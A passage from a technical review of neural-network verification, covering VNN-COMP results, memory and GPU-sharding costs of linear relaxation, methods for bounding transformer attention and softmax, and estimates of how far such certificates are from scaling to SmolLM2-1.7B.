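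Results from Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed one of the new benchmarks, show more clearly how network size affects verification. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six classifiers trained to be certifiable, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, widening the network raised its accuracy from 83.54% to 85.37% but lowered its certified accuracy from 66.04% to 60.28%. The verifier timed out on 14.33% of images, up from 6.58%. On TinyImageNet, the wider network had slightly higher accuracy and certified accuracy, but timeouts still rose from 2.36% to 4.01%.

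The number of false proofs in the competition is unclear. The organizers list 1,135 incorrect results, but this count also includes missing counterexamples. Agate, a new tool, accounts for 955 of the incorrect results, and its developer reports that a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT has 94 and α,β-CROWN has one. False proofs can also go uncounted, because the organizers usually discover one only when another tool produces a counterexample. For some instances, such as 100 networks built from logical formulas, they know the answer in advance. SobolBox answered "proved" 204 times based on sampling, which its developer calls unsound. In the long term, the organizers aim to require tools to submit proofs that others can check.

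Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the previous round, which α,β-CROWN also won.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked tools | 7 | 13 |
| Benchmarks, both tracks | 25 | 30 |
| Largest network with a stated size | 138 million parameters | 138 million parameters |
| Networks in the transformer benchmark | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters |
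| Largest graphics card | 24 GB | 24 GB |

The competition attracted more tools and problems, but its networks did not get larger. There was some progress on the hard problems. The VGG-16, transformer and traffic-sign benchmarks were in a secondary track in 2025, but in 2026 at least half of the participants voted to include them in the main track.

### How linear relaxation uses memory

CROWN, the linear relaxation inside α,β-CROWN, starts at the output and works backwards. It keeps a matrix A that gives the coefficient of each neuron in the current layer in a bound on each output. To cross an activation function, it multiplies each neuron's column by the slope of the line that bounds that neuron. To cross a linear layer, it multiplies A by that layer's weights. For three linear layers with activations between them, this gives

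A = W₃ Λ₂ W₂ Λ₁ W₁,

where Λ₁ and Λ₂ contain the slopes. The result relates the outputs directly to the inputs.

The slopes depend on the range of each neuron's input. If the input to a ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the line above the curve has slope u/(u − l). The verifier therefore needs ranges for all hidden neurons before it can bound the output. To get tight ranges, it runs a separate backward pass from every hidden layer, and A then has one row for each neuron in that layer. SmolLM2's terabyte of coefficients comes from computing these intermediate bounds.

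### Splitting the matrices across GPUs

In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) add two techniques used to train large models to the software behind α,β-CROWN, and test both on two GPUs.

Tensor parallelism divides the calculation itself. Take two successive linear layers with matrices W₁ and W₂.

1. Each GPU stores half the rows of W₁, which are the weights that produce half of the neurons between the layers.
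2. Each GPU stores the matching half of the columns of W₂, which are the weights that read those neurons.
3. On the backward pass, each GPU takes the columns of A for its own neurons, multiplies them by their slopes, and then multiplies the result by its half of W₁.
4. The GPUs add their two results. The sum is the matrix that a single GPU would have computed from the same slopes.

Within such a pair of layers, called a sharded zone, no GPU holds more than half of the weights or of the coefficients. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured peak memory on a network with 4,096 inputs, one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons and one output. It fell from 26.8 gigabytes on one GPU to 13.5 on each of two, a factor of 1.985.

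That network has more than a billion weights, yet one 48-gigabyte card could run CROWN on it without splitting. It has only one hidden layer, so it needs almost none of the backward passes that make SmolLM2 so demanding. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how much memory a verifier needs.

Step 3 requires each GPU to already have the slopes for its neurons. In deeper networks, computing a tight range for a neuron inside a zone would take a separate backward pass, with the GPUs exchanging data at every step. This would use some of the memory saved by the split. Vorobyov and Ilyushin instead use intervals for these ranges, which require much less communication. They still compute the final bound with a backward pass, but its slopes are poor when the intervals are too wide.

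The error from this substitution grows quickly with depth. On a digit classifier with one zone and no activation inside it, the bounds matched those from a single GPU to within rounding error. With two zones the lower bound was off by up to 5.64, and with three by up to 792. The bounds were sound in every test, but a bound that is off by hundreds is very unlikely to prove anything about a digit. The error grew about 140-fold from two zones to three, which is roughly what the earlier estimate for random weights predicts. At a width of 256, that estimate gives a factor of about 13 per linear layer, or about 160 for the two layers in an added zone.

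Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the storage. Each GPU keeps half of every weight matrix. Just before computing a layer, the GPUs exchange halves so that both hold the whole matrix, and afterward each discards the half it received. Each GPU performs the same operations in the same order as a single GPU would, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran eight comparisons and found a difference of exactly zero in each.

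The drawback is that every GPU still holds all of A. For d square layers of width h, with P GPUs and C coefficient matrices in memory at once, they estimate that each GPU stores the following number of values.

| Method | Numbers stored per GPU |
|---|---|
| One GPU | (d + C) h² |
| Tensor parallelism | (d + C) h² / P |
| Fully sharded | (d/P + 1 + C) h² |

Adding GPUs brings the last expression down toward (1 + C)h² but no lower, because every GPU still holds one full weight matrix and all the coefficients.

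This estimate gives a saving of 12% to 21% in peak memory for four layers and two GPUs. The measured saving on wide networks was 34% to 39%, and the memory in use before the analysis began fell by 80% to 90%. Splitting the weights cannot explain most of the saving in peak memory. The weights of the largest eight-layer test network take up about half a gigabyte, so halving them saves about a quarter of a gigabyte, yet peak memory fell by 6.5 gigabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute the excess to extra buffers that the software sets up on a single GPU and the sharded version partly avoids. A single-GPU program with fewer buffers might save much of the same memory, so these percentages may not apply to other verifiers.

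### What fills the memory during branching

Branch and bound also takes a lot of memory. For an unstable ReLU, any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 stays on or below the curve, and the choice of slope affects the final bound. α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes step by step to raise the lower bound. The best slopes differ between rival answers and between subproblems, so the software stores a separate set for each combination. It also processes hundreds or thousands of subproblems at once to keep the GPU busy.

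| Network | Weights | Subproblems per batch | Peak on one GPU | Peak per GPU, weights split over two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 1.5 MB | 512 | 212 MB | 216 MB |
| Digit classifier | 1.5 MB | 4,096 | 1,537 MB | 1,541 MB |
| CIFAR-100 classifier | 95 MB | none needed | 4,611 MB | 4,642 MB |

For the digit classifier, the slopes take up about 1.5 gigabytes, a thousand times as much as the weights. Splitting the weights among GPUs saves no measurable memory, and the exchange between GPUs adds 4 megabytes. The CIFAR-100 classifier needed over 4 gigabytes for slopes, even though the verifier proved its property before any branching. One of the competition's small transformers, with 0.3 megabytes of weights, peaked at 1,020 megabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that future work should divide the slopes among GPUs, which they have not yet done.

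Their first comparison had instead shown a 27-fold advantage for the sharded version. They traced this advantage to settings that gave the two versions different amounts of work, and added an option that makes both process the same subproblems.

In SmolLM2, a 128-token prompt passes through about 25 million gate neurons (24 × 8,192 × 128), the ones to which the model applies SiLU. Storing one 32-bit slope for each would take about 100 megabytes for a single rival token and a single subproblem. A batch of 4,096 subproblems would need over 400 gigabytes. This estimate leaves out attention, the slopes used for intermediate bounds and the other 49,150 rival tokens.

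Uncertain weights also enlarge the description that a verifier carries. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, present the latest version of NNV, which came fifth in the 2026 competition. It represents a set of values as

c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m,

where c is a centre, the vectors v give directions of change, and linear constraints limit the coefficients α. The vectors usually describe changes to the input. NNV3 can also use them for changes to the weights, including changes as large as the rounding error of a low-bit format.

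One test of NNV3 used a digit classifier with about 1.6 million weights. Every weight in the fourth layer could move by up to 0.2% of the layer's range, the largest error that eight-bit rounding would cause. NNV3 proved that 69 of 100 images kept a safe classification, compared with 13 for an earlier method. The experiment changed only one layer at a time, and four-bit rounding causes errors about 17 times as large. When several layers or a wide one can change, NNV3 has to track more directions of variation, and the later layers take much longer to analyze. NNV3 also does not yet model fixed-point arithmetic, so the analysis assumes that the network computes with the rounded weights in ordinary arithmetic. Where sets become too large to compute, NNV3 can fall back on sampling, which gives a statistical guarantee.

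### Preparing the analysis in advance

A general verifier must work out much of a network's layout while it runs. In a convolutional network, for example, each neuron depends only on a small window of the previous layer, so most entries of A are zero. Two successive convolutions with three-neuron windows have a combined window five neurons wide. Existing tools use these patterns to save memory, but they recompute them during every analysis, and the GPU sits idle while the CPU determines which blocks to multiply and how to store the result.

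*Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes Scepter, a system that separates the layout of the blocks, which depends on the architecture, from the numbers in them, which depend on the weights and the input region. Scepter first goes through the whole analysis using only the blocks' shapes and positions, and records the arithmetic that each step will require. This produces a program for one architecture that consists almost entirely of GPU arithmetic and can be reused with other weights and input regions. Singh and colleagues prove that, in exact arithmetic, the program gives the same bounds as the general analysis, so Scepter speeds up an analysis without tightening its bounds.

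The evaluation compares Scepter with six existing systems, using eight analyses on 44 networks. Each run was limited to 1,000 seconds on an 80-gigabyte GPU. The analyses include plain intervals, a zonotope method called DeepZ, and DeepPoly, a widely used linear relaxation. Scepter completed DeepPoly on ResNet50, which has 2.94 million neurons, and on VGG-16, which has 13.6 million. No other tested system completed DeepPoly on a network with more than about 968,000 neurons. α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on ResNet50 and out of time on VGG-16.

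These are counts of neurons. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, ten times its number of neurons, and a network with wide dense layers can have thousands of times as many parameters as neurons. Scepter's limit on neurons therefore can't be compared directly with SmolLM2's 1.7 billion parameters.

A DeepPoly analysis of VGG-16 completes if it returns bounds on the network's scores before time or memory runs out, but those bounds may be too wide to prove any image robust. The main results include running times and completed analyses, but not the share of images certified on the two largest networks. Interval bounds illustrate the difference between completing an analysis and certifying an image. The auto_LiRPA library, which α,β-CROWN relies on, already computed these bounds for VGG-16, and the same analysis would complete on SmolLM2 too.

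On average, Scepter ran DeepPoly 5.69 times as fast as auto_LiRPA, 6.57 times as fast as GPUPoly, and 30.7 times as fast as Neuton, the system it builds on. The speedup depends strongly on network size, which the averages obscure because 28 of the 44 networks have fewer than 10,000 neurons. The next table shows Scepter's speed relative to auto_LiRPA on networks that both completed.

| Analysis | Under 10,000 neurons | 10,000 to 100,000 | 100,000 to 1 million | ResNet50 | VGG-16 |
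|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 8.48× | 2.87× | 1.95× | auto_LiRPA failed | auto_LiRPA failed |
| CROWN-IBP | 17.34× | 7.12× | 4.70× | 2.77× | 1.26× |
| Intervals | 25.65× | 8.72× | 5.01× | 3.02× | 1.22× |

On a small network, the GPU finishes its arithmetic quickly and spends much of its time waiting for the CPU, so removing the wait helps a lot. On a large network, the arithmetic probably takes most of the time, and Scepter has to do it too, so removing the wait helps less. GPUPoly is an exception, since Scepter's lead over it with DeepPoly rises from 6.02 to 9.32 across the first three size groups.

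Memory use also improved, though by less. For DeepPoly, peak memory was 1.4 times lower than with auto_LiRPA and 3.14 times lower than with Neuton. DeepZ, whose description grows with every unstable neuron, still did not complete on ResNet50 or VGG-16. The largest network it completed on was ResNet18, with 558,000 neurons.

A faster verifier can prove more properties in the same time if it splits the input region. Smaller regions give tighter bounds, so a property that the verifier can't prove over the whole region may be provable on every piece. Singh and colleagues tested splitting on 80 stability properties of a quadrotor controller, with a limit of 25 seconds for each. The procedure solved all 80 within 19 seconds using bounds from Scepter, but only 12 using bounds from auto_LiRPA, running out of time on the other 68. Scepter processed a median of 6.27 million pieces per second, about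 five times the rate of auto_LiRPA.

The 68 extra proofs are for a very small network, which the competition's organizers list as having 275 parameters and six inputs. On a second set of control problems, auto_LiRPA already solved 32 of 36 instances, and Scepter's speed allowed it to solve only one more.

### What would carry over to SmolLM2

Splitting SmolLM2's weights across GPUs would help very little, because at 32 bits each they take up 6.8 gigabytes and fit on one of the competition's 24-gigabyte cards. The memory shortage comes from the coefficients and slopes, and fully sharded data parallelism leaves a full copy of them on every GPU. Tensor parallelism divides the coefficients, but the current version computes the intermediate ranges with interval bounds, so it would fail on SmolLM2 for the same reason as CROWN-IBP.

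Vorobyov and Ilyushin suggest a hybrid that would exchange coefficients between GPUs at chosen points and recover most of the tightness. They did not build it, because the fully sharded version already gave exact agreement on the networks they had. For SmolLM2, the hybrid would be the more useful of the two directions. With enough GPUs, it could make the terabyte of coefficients manageable, though the GPUs would have to exchange a lot of data. It would not reduce the arithmetic, which by the earlier estimate takes one GPU more than two days for the first feed-forward layer alone.

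Scepter's record with VGG-16 is encouraging for SmolLM2 in neuron count but not in sparsity. SmolLM2 has about 197,000 gate neurons per token, so a 69-token prompt involves about as many as VGG-16 has neurons. But VGG-16 is mostly convolutional, and its small windows keep the coefficient matrices sparse. Each of SmolLM2's gate neurons takes all 2,048 numbers for its token as input. After the first attention step, these numbers also depend on every earlier token, which leaves far fewer zeros to exploit. Singh and colleagues tested fully connected, convolutional and residual networks but no transformers. If the trend in their speedups continues, preparing the analysis in advance would save little time on matrices this large.

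Input splitting doesn't scale to these models either. Halving the range of each of the quadrotor controller's six inputs gives 64 pieces, while halving the range of each of the 2,048 coordinates in one SmolLM2 token's embedding gives 2²⁰⁴⁸. A verifier could split only a few well-chosen coordinates, but the others would still produce most of the width in the bounds.

Linear relaxation may be too loose to prove anything about SmolLM2, even with unlimited memory. Each activation function adds error, and the errors build up over the model's 24 layers. The competition's transformers have at most three layers, and their designers trained them against attacks, which makes bounds easier to prove than on a model trained only to predict text.

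## Bounding attention in transformers

The estimates for SmolLM2-1.7B so far have left out attention, the step in which tokens exchange information. A ReLU layer multiplies uncertain activations by fixed weights and then applies ReLU to each result separately, whereas attention multiplies uncertain activations by each other and uses softmax, a function in which each output depends on every input. In 2026, researchers published several new ways to bound these operations, and two of the papers include tests on a pretrained language model.

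### Queries, keys and values

The attention in each layer has several heads that run in parallel (32 in SmolLM2). A head multiplies each token's normalized vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then updates token i in three steps.

1. For each token j up to and including i, it computes a score s_j, which is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by the square root of their length.
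2. Softmax turns the scores into weights, a_j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_i)), which are positive and sum to 1.
3. The output is the average of the values under these weights, a_1v_1 + … + a_iv_i.

Step 1 multiplies an uncertain query by an uncertain key, and step 3 multiplies an uncertain weight by an uncertain value. Interval arithmetic can bound these products, but it treats the factors as if they varied independently. When a token attends to itself, for example, its query and key depend on the same numbers. If both equal x, with x in [−1, 1], their product x² lies in [0, 1], but interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1].

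The estimate of the loss for SmolLM2 again assumes random Gaussian weights and a box of radius 0.001 around normalized inputs of typical size 1. Queries and keys have 64 numbers each, and each number has an interval radius of 0.036. Each of the 64 products then has a radius of about 0.059, and the score, which is their sum divided by 8, has a radius of about 0.47. The true radius is about 0.07, so intervals overstate it more than sixfold even before softmax. This estimate leaves out the rotation that encodes token positions.

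### Linear bounds on a product

Linear relaxation has to replace each product xy with linear functions of x and y. Suppose x lies in [l_x, u_x] and y lies in [l_y, u_y]. Neither x − l_x nor y − l_y can be negative, so their product can't be either. Expanding it gives a lower bound,

xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y,

and the same argument with the upper ends gives another,

xy ≥ u_y x + u_x y − u_x u_y.

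Each of these bounds is a plane. For x and y in [−1, 1], the lower bounds are −x − y − 1 and x + y − 1. At x = y = 1, where the product is 1, the second is exact and the first gives −3. At x = y = −1, where the product is also 1, the first is exact and the second gives −3. There is a similar pair of upper bounds. Shi and colleagues, who introduced linear relaxation for transformers in 2020, used the same plane from each pair for every product.

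Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* that both lower planes, and any weighted average of them, have the same average distance from xy. A verifier can therefore use different weights for each product. Their verifier adjusts the weights by gradient descent to raise the lower bound on the margin, much as α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes for ReLU.

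They also tried bounding xy from below with a curved surface and using its tangent planes. For the square above, the surface is (x + y)²/2 − 1, and its average distance from xy is 2/3, compared with 1 for the planes. But a linear verifier can only use the tangent planes, and for every tangent plane some mix is at least as high throughout the rectangle. This is because the maximum of the two original planes is the highest convex function that stays below xy. The mixes also did better in the experiments.

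Huang and colleagues tested sentiment classifiers similar to BERT, with one to three layers and vectors of 256 numbers, trained on Yelp reviews or on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). They let one token's embedding vary by up to ε and searched for the largest ε at which the verifier could still prove that the classification would not change. The table gives the average ε over 60 cases for Yelp and 50 for SST.

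| Layers | Yelp, fixed planes | Yelp, mixed planes | SST, fixed planes | SST, mixed planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0262 | 0.0275 | 0.0346 | 0.0348 |
| 2 | 0.0164 | 0.0173 | 0.0244 | 0.0249 |
| 3 | 0.0103 | 0.0112 | 0.0204 | 0.0210 |

Mixing the planes raises the provable radius by 1% to 9%, with the largest gains at three layers. Adding a layer reduces the radius by 16% to 37%. One of the new methods gave the largest radius in about 85% of comparisons, though the count is approximate because one entry lists 54 wins among 50 cases. The experiments don't support the introduction's stronger claim that the method verifies 85% of the instances that existing methods can't.

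At three layers, checking one radius took up to 100 seconds, compared with up to 21 seconds for the fixed planes. Huang and colleagues did not try larger pretrained models because current verification techniques and their GPUs were too limited. They also avoided perturbing more than three tokens at once because the provable radius would have been too small to compare methods.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the same pairs of planes by means of ReLU. If U₁ and U₂ are the two upper bounds, the lower of them equals

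U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂).

Any technique for bounding a ReLU then also works for a product. One version of their method chooses between the planes by a simple rule, and the other uses an optimizer to search for the best ReLU bounds. Replacing the ReLU with a line of slope λ through zero gives (1 − λ)U₁ + λU₂, which is one of the mixes that Huang and colleagues use. The two groups therefore seem to have found the same family of bounds independently.

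Liu and colleagues evaluated their method on ten sentiment models, including TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT, with 140 verification tasks for each. They report tighter results than the fixed planes on most of the 1,400 tasks, though their method takes more time. No linear bound on a single product can improve on the best mix, so tighter bounds require considering several operations together.

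### Softmax over a box of scores

Suppose a head attends to three tokens with values 1, 2 and 4, and each score lies in [−0.5, 0.5], which is about the uncertainty that interval bounds gave for SmolLM2. The output is a weighted average of the values, so it must lie between 1 and 4.

A simple verifier bounds the numerator and denominator of each weight separately. The numerator lies between e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.607 and e^(0.5) ≈ 1.649. The denominator is the sum of three such numbers, so it lies between 1.820 and 4.946. Dividing the extremes bounds each weight to [0.123, 0.906]. The three upper bounds sum to 2.72 and the three lower bounds to 0.37, although the actual weights always sum to 1. Multiplying these ranges by the values gives an output between 0.86 and 6.34, and the upper bound exceeds all three values.

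Part of the error arises because a weight's numerator also appears in its denominator. Dividing both by e^(s_j) gives

a_j = 1 / (1 + the sum of e^(s_l − s_j) over the other tokens l),

which is largest when s_j is at its upper end and the other scores are at their lower ends. The range for each weight shrinks to [0.155, 0.576], which is exact for that weight taken alone. But the three upper bounds still sum to 1.73. A verifier can also require the weights to sum to 1, and then the most it can do to lower the output is to move weight from the token with value 4 to the token with value 1.

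| What the verifier uses | Bounds on the output |
|---|---|
| Numerator and denominator separately | 0.86 to 6.34 |
| The exact range of each weight | 1.09 to 4.03 |
| The exact ranges, with weights summing to 1 | 1.73 to 3.00 |
| The exact optimum over all the scores | 1.85 to 2.94 |

Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, show how to compute the last row quickly. Raising one token's score while the others stay fixed moves the output steadily towards that token's value, so the extremes occur when every score is at one end of its range. There are eight such combinations with three tokens and 2¹²⁸ with 128, but the output is smallest when the tokens with the lowest values have their highest scores and the rest have their lowest. After sorting the tokens by value, we only need to find where to switch from high scores to low ones.

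In the example, this leaves four candidates. Raising no score gives 2.33, raising the score of the token with value 1 gives 1.85, raising those with values 1 and 2 gives 1.89, and raising all three gives 2.33 again, so the minimum is 1.85. For K tokens there are K + 1 candidates, and a program can check them all in one pass after sorting. A verifier sorts lower bounds on how much each weight contributes to the margin.

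Rezazadeh and Davoodi added this calculation to a CROWN-style verifier and tested it on small image classifiers that treat patches of an image as tokens. On a 16-token model that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the verifier certified 77.8% of correctly classified images at ε = 0.03, up from 20.3%. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. They also tested a complete block, with attention and a feed-forward part, on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photographs. Certified accuracy over all test images rose from 5.6% to 14.0% at ε = 0.02. Softmax was therefore the main obstacle in the easiest task but not in the others.

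Longer inputs were harder to certify. In a synthetic test at ε = 0.02, the certified share fell from 18% with four tokens to 0.7% with 16 and to zero with 32 or more. Attacks on the longer inputs still left the average margin slightly above zero, so many of the uncertified cases may have been robust.

No sound method that uses only the score intervals and the coefficients can improve on this calculation, because such a method must allow for every combination of scores in the box. A tighter bound needs information about which scores and values can occur together.

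### Connecting scores with values

The same token vector determines both a key and a value, so a change that raises a token's score may also lower its value. Suppose one token has score x and value 1 − x, where x lies in [−0.5, 0.5], and another has score and value both fixed at zero. The largest possible output is about 0.57, at x = −0.5. A method that bounds the score and the value separately multiplies the largest attention weight, 0.62, by the largest value, 1.5, and gets an upper bound of 0.93.

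Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, keeps this connection by adding a variable for each product of two uncertain quantities. The method requires the matrix of these products to be positive semidefinite, a condition that every matrix of actual products satisfies and that efficient solvers can handle. The solver represents the lower bound on each exponential exactly and uses a straight line between the endpoints as the upper bound.

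The error of Ataei's bound shrinks with the square of the perturbation radius. Halving the radius roughly halves the range over which the output can move. It also halves the error of an interval bound, so that error stays the same fraction of the range. The error of Ataei's bound falls to a quarter, which halves it as a fraction of the range. Ataei's bound is therefore nearly exact for small enough regions, but it stops being useful once the scores can move by about 1.

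Ataei also shows that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard when the query and at least one key can both vary within boxes, even for one head with two tokens. Once the score between the two tokens can range over an interval of length 1.12 to 2, no efficient method can always compute the worst case to within 1/200 of the output's range, unless P = NP. These results concern the hardest possible heads, and trained heads may be easier.

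With a fixed query, the problem becomes easy. Write h_j for the part of token j's value that matters to the property. The output can exceed a number λ only if

e^(s_1)(h_1 − λ) + … + e^(s_i)(h_i − λ) > 0

for some allowed input. Each term depends on a single token, so the verifier can maximize the terms one at a time and then adjust λ until the maximum of the sum is exactly zero. That λ is the worst case.

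The same method works for lists of word replacements if the verifier repeats it for each candidate at the query position. In the earlier example of 20 words with five options each, finding the exact worst case for one first-layer head requires only about 475 scores between the query and the other words. The shortcut doesn't work in the second layer, because the vector at each position there depends on several words, so the number of possible vectors is again a product of list lengths.

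Ataei tested the method on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers. Its bounds were tighter on every head than those from CROWN and α-CROWN, a version of CROWN with optimized slopes, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. These linear bounds are looser largely because they add up worst cases found separately for each operation, even though there may be no single input that produces them all.

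These tests perturb the normalized vectors that each head takes as input, rather than propagating a change to the prompt through earlier layers. That propagation would be the difficult part on SmolLM2. By the earlier estimate, the true uncertainty is about 0.03 per coordinate after one feed-forward layer. With a box of that size, a score in the second layer could move by nearly 2 in either direction, which is beyond the range where Ataei's bound is accurate.

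### Attention certificates for GPT-2 small

Zhang and colleagues, whose result for GPT-2 medium appeared earlier, also tried to carry perturbations through the layers of GPT-2 small. The main property they consider is whether, for a given head and query position, the same token keeps the highest attention weight throughout the region. This property does not guarantee that the model's answer stays the same, because other heads and the feed-forward layers also affect it. A head can also shift its attention without changing the answer.

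Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so proving this property only requires comparing scores. A zonotope describes each query and key as a sum of terms with coefficients between −1 and 1. Multiplying a query by a key produces products of these coefficients, which Zhang and colleagues keep instead of replacing with linear bounds. For x² with x in [−1, 1], this gives the correct range of [0, 1]. The scores of two competing tokens also use the same query, so some of their uncertainty cancels when they are subtracted. The favoured token is certified if the highest possible value of each rival's score minus the favoured token's score is negative.

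Each prompt had eight tokens, and every coordinate of every embedding could move by up to 0.001. The results for heads in the first two layers cover 480 cases each, from five prompts, and those for the third layer cover 96 cases from one prompt. The attack column gives the share of cases in which neither random sampling nor an attack changed the favoured token, which is the most that a sound method could certify.

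| Layer of the head | No change found by attacks | Zhang and colleagues | Intervals | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 72.7% | 70.2% | 52.3% | 43.5% |
| Second | 78.1% | 47.9% | 26.9% | 0.2% |
| Third | 62.5% | 27.1% | 21.9% | 4.2% |

In the first layer, the method certifies nearly every case that could be certified, and most of the rest are unstable. By the third layer, it certifies less than half of the cases that the attacks failed to break, and its certification rate is only five percentage points higher than that of interval bounds.

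Surprisingly, intervals do better than linear bounds here, because the interval method in this comparison first combines the query and key matrices into one, which lets some contributions from the 64 products cancel before it takes absolute values. The linear method bounds each product separately and loses that cancellation. The interval figures for the later layers also probably benefit from Zhang and colleagues' own description of what the earlier layers can produce. In a matching test on BERT-tiny, a model with 4.4 million parameters, all the methods used that description. Plain intervals carried through one layer of BERT-tiny had widths of around 10¹⁵, because the lower bound on the variance in the normalization came close to zero.

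The comparison may have let tokens attend to later tokens, which GPT-2 does not allow. In GPT-2 the first token can attend only to itself, so one position in eight should pass automatically under any method. But linear bounds certified only 0.2% of the cases in the second layer, or one in 480.

#### What happened layer by layer

The most direct way to reach a later layer is to pass the set description through each operation in turn. Zhang and colleagues tried this on a four-layer synthetic transformer that represents each token by only eight numbers. With ε = 0.005, the method certified 12.5% of cases in the third layer and none in the fourth. Each operation added independent error terms, and the next layer multiplied these terms when it took products of queries and keys.

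Approximating all the earlier layers at once by their slope raised the figures to 95% in the third layer and 85% in the fourth, with the same model and ε. For the second layer of GPT-2 small, the paper reports 0% for layer-by-layer propagation and 47.9% for the slope method. Elsewhere it attributes a 0% result for that layer to a simpler method that puts a plain box around the first layer's output, so it isn't clear whether the 0% comes from layer-by-layer propagation or from the simpler method.

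The slope method estimates its error by taking the largest departure from a straight line among 30 sampled points and enlarging it by a safety factor. Zhang and colleagues defend this estimate by noting that, on the synthetic model, it never exceeded 1.33% of a proved upper bound on the error. But the true error could be anywhere below that bound, including above the estimate. The certificates for the second and third layers are therefore not proofs, and they have no stated confidence level.

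Some of the published figures could not come from a sound method. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, where no sampling is involved, Zhang and colleagues also certify that the favoured token keeps at least 20% of the attention. They report certifying 95.4% of cases, although only 89.0% survived the attacks. At ε = 0.005, they certify 85.4% and only 44.8% survived. They explain the gap by saying that the attack finds damaging changes in cases the method has certified, which means those certificates are false. The 85% for the fourth layer of the synthetic model is also impossible, because attacks had changed the favoured token in 20% of those cases. The figures for the favoured token in GPT-2 small contain no such contradiction, but they were probably produced with some of the same code.

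#### From attention to the next token

Zhang and colleagues also report certificates for GPT-2 small's next token, which involve all 12 layers. They apply the slope method to the 20 highest-scoring tokens. For the other 50,237 tokens, they estimate how far the model's final vector can move by doubling the largest movement in 20 random samples.

| ε | No change found by attacks | Reported as certified |
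|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 100% | 98% |
| 0.001 | 96% | 92% |
| 0.002 | 90% | 40% |

The rates are higher than for attention at ε = 0.001, perhaps because the next token often has a wide margin while a head may divide its attention almost equally between two tokens. But these results depend on sampling throughout. An earlier version used a safety factor of 1.5 instead of 2, and attacks broke two of the certificates. Zhang and colleagues then raised the factor until no failures remained among the 150 combinations of prompt and ε they tested, which does not rule out failures on other prompts.

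The regions are also small compared with any change of wording. Zhang and colleagues found that even the closest pair of token embeddings in BERT-tiny differed by 0.030 in some coordinate, 15 times the largest ε in the table. If GPT-2's embeddings are similarly spaced, these regions contain no text except the original prompt.

### The distance to 24 layers

The next table lists the largest model in each study and how much of that model the certificates cover. It lists Zhang and colleagues' results separately for each property because the evidence differs between properties.

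| Study | Largest model | Depth covered | Perturbation region | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Sentiment classifier, about 1.6 million parameters without embeddings | 3 layers, the whole model | One token's embedding, ε of 0.01 to 0.02 on average | Predicted class |
| Rezazadeh and Davoodi | Small image classifiers | A full attention block | All pixels, ε up to 0.05 | Predicted class |
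| Liu and colleagues | TinyBERT | The whole model | Embeddings of selected words | Predicted class |
| Ataei | GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | One head at a time | Normalized vectors that the head takes as input | Head's output in one direction |
| Zhang and colleagues, without sampling | GPT-2 small | Attention in the first layer | All embeddings, ε up to 0.005 | Token with the highest weight |
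| Zhang and colleagues, with sampling | GPT-2 medium, 355 million parameters | Attention in the second layer of 24 | All embeddings, ε up to 0.001 | Token with the highest weight |
| Zhang and colleagues, with sampling | GPT-2 small | 12 layers, the whole model | All embeddings, ε up to 0.002 | Next token |

GPT-2 medium has as many layers as SmolLM2, but the certificates for GPT-2 medium stop at attention in its second layer. Among whole models with a stated depth and a proof that doesn't depend on sampling, the largest is Huang and colleagues' three-layer classifier. SmolLM2 is eight times as deep, represents each token by eight times as many numbers, and has about a thousand times as many parameters outside its embeddings. Its chosen token also has 49,151 alternatives, compared with one for the chosen class in a two-class sentiment classifier.

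In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the provable radius shrank by an average of 36% per layer on Yelp and 22% on SST as depth increased from one layer to three. If it continued to shrink at those rates, it would be about 0.000001 at 24 layers on Yelp and 0.0001 on SST. These figures extrapolate from three small models per dataset with only one perturbed token, so they could easily be wrong by several orders of magnitude. They are still far larger than the 10⁻⁷² that plain intervals would require on SmolLM2. But bfloat16 numbers near 0.1 are about 0.0005 apart, so for an embedding coordinate of that size, neither radius would reach the next bfloat16 number.

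## How rounding changes the width of interval bounds

The earlier estimates for SmolLM2-1.7B used unrounded weights and activations. With fixed scales, rounding the weights or activations changes the average interval width very little. Computing the scales at run time makes intervals wider, and rounding activations removes much of linear relaxation's advantage over intervals. The SmolLM2 figures below are again original estimates, for random Gaussian weights and a box of radius 0.001 around activations of typical size 1.

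### Rounding the weights

Weight-only quantization adds no uncertainty to the bounds, because a verifier that analyses the quantized model uses the exact rounded weights. The rounding errors would matter only in a proof that also covered the original weights.

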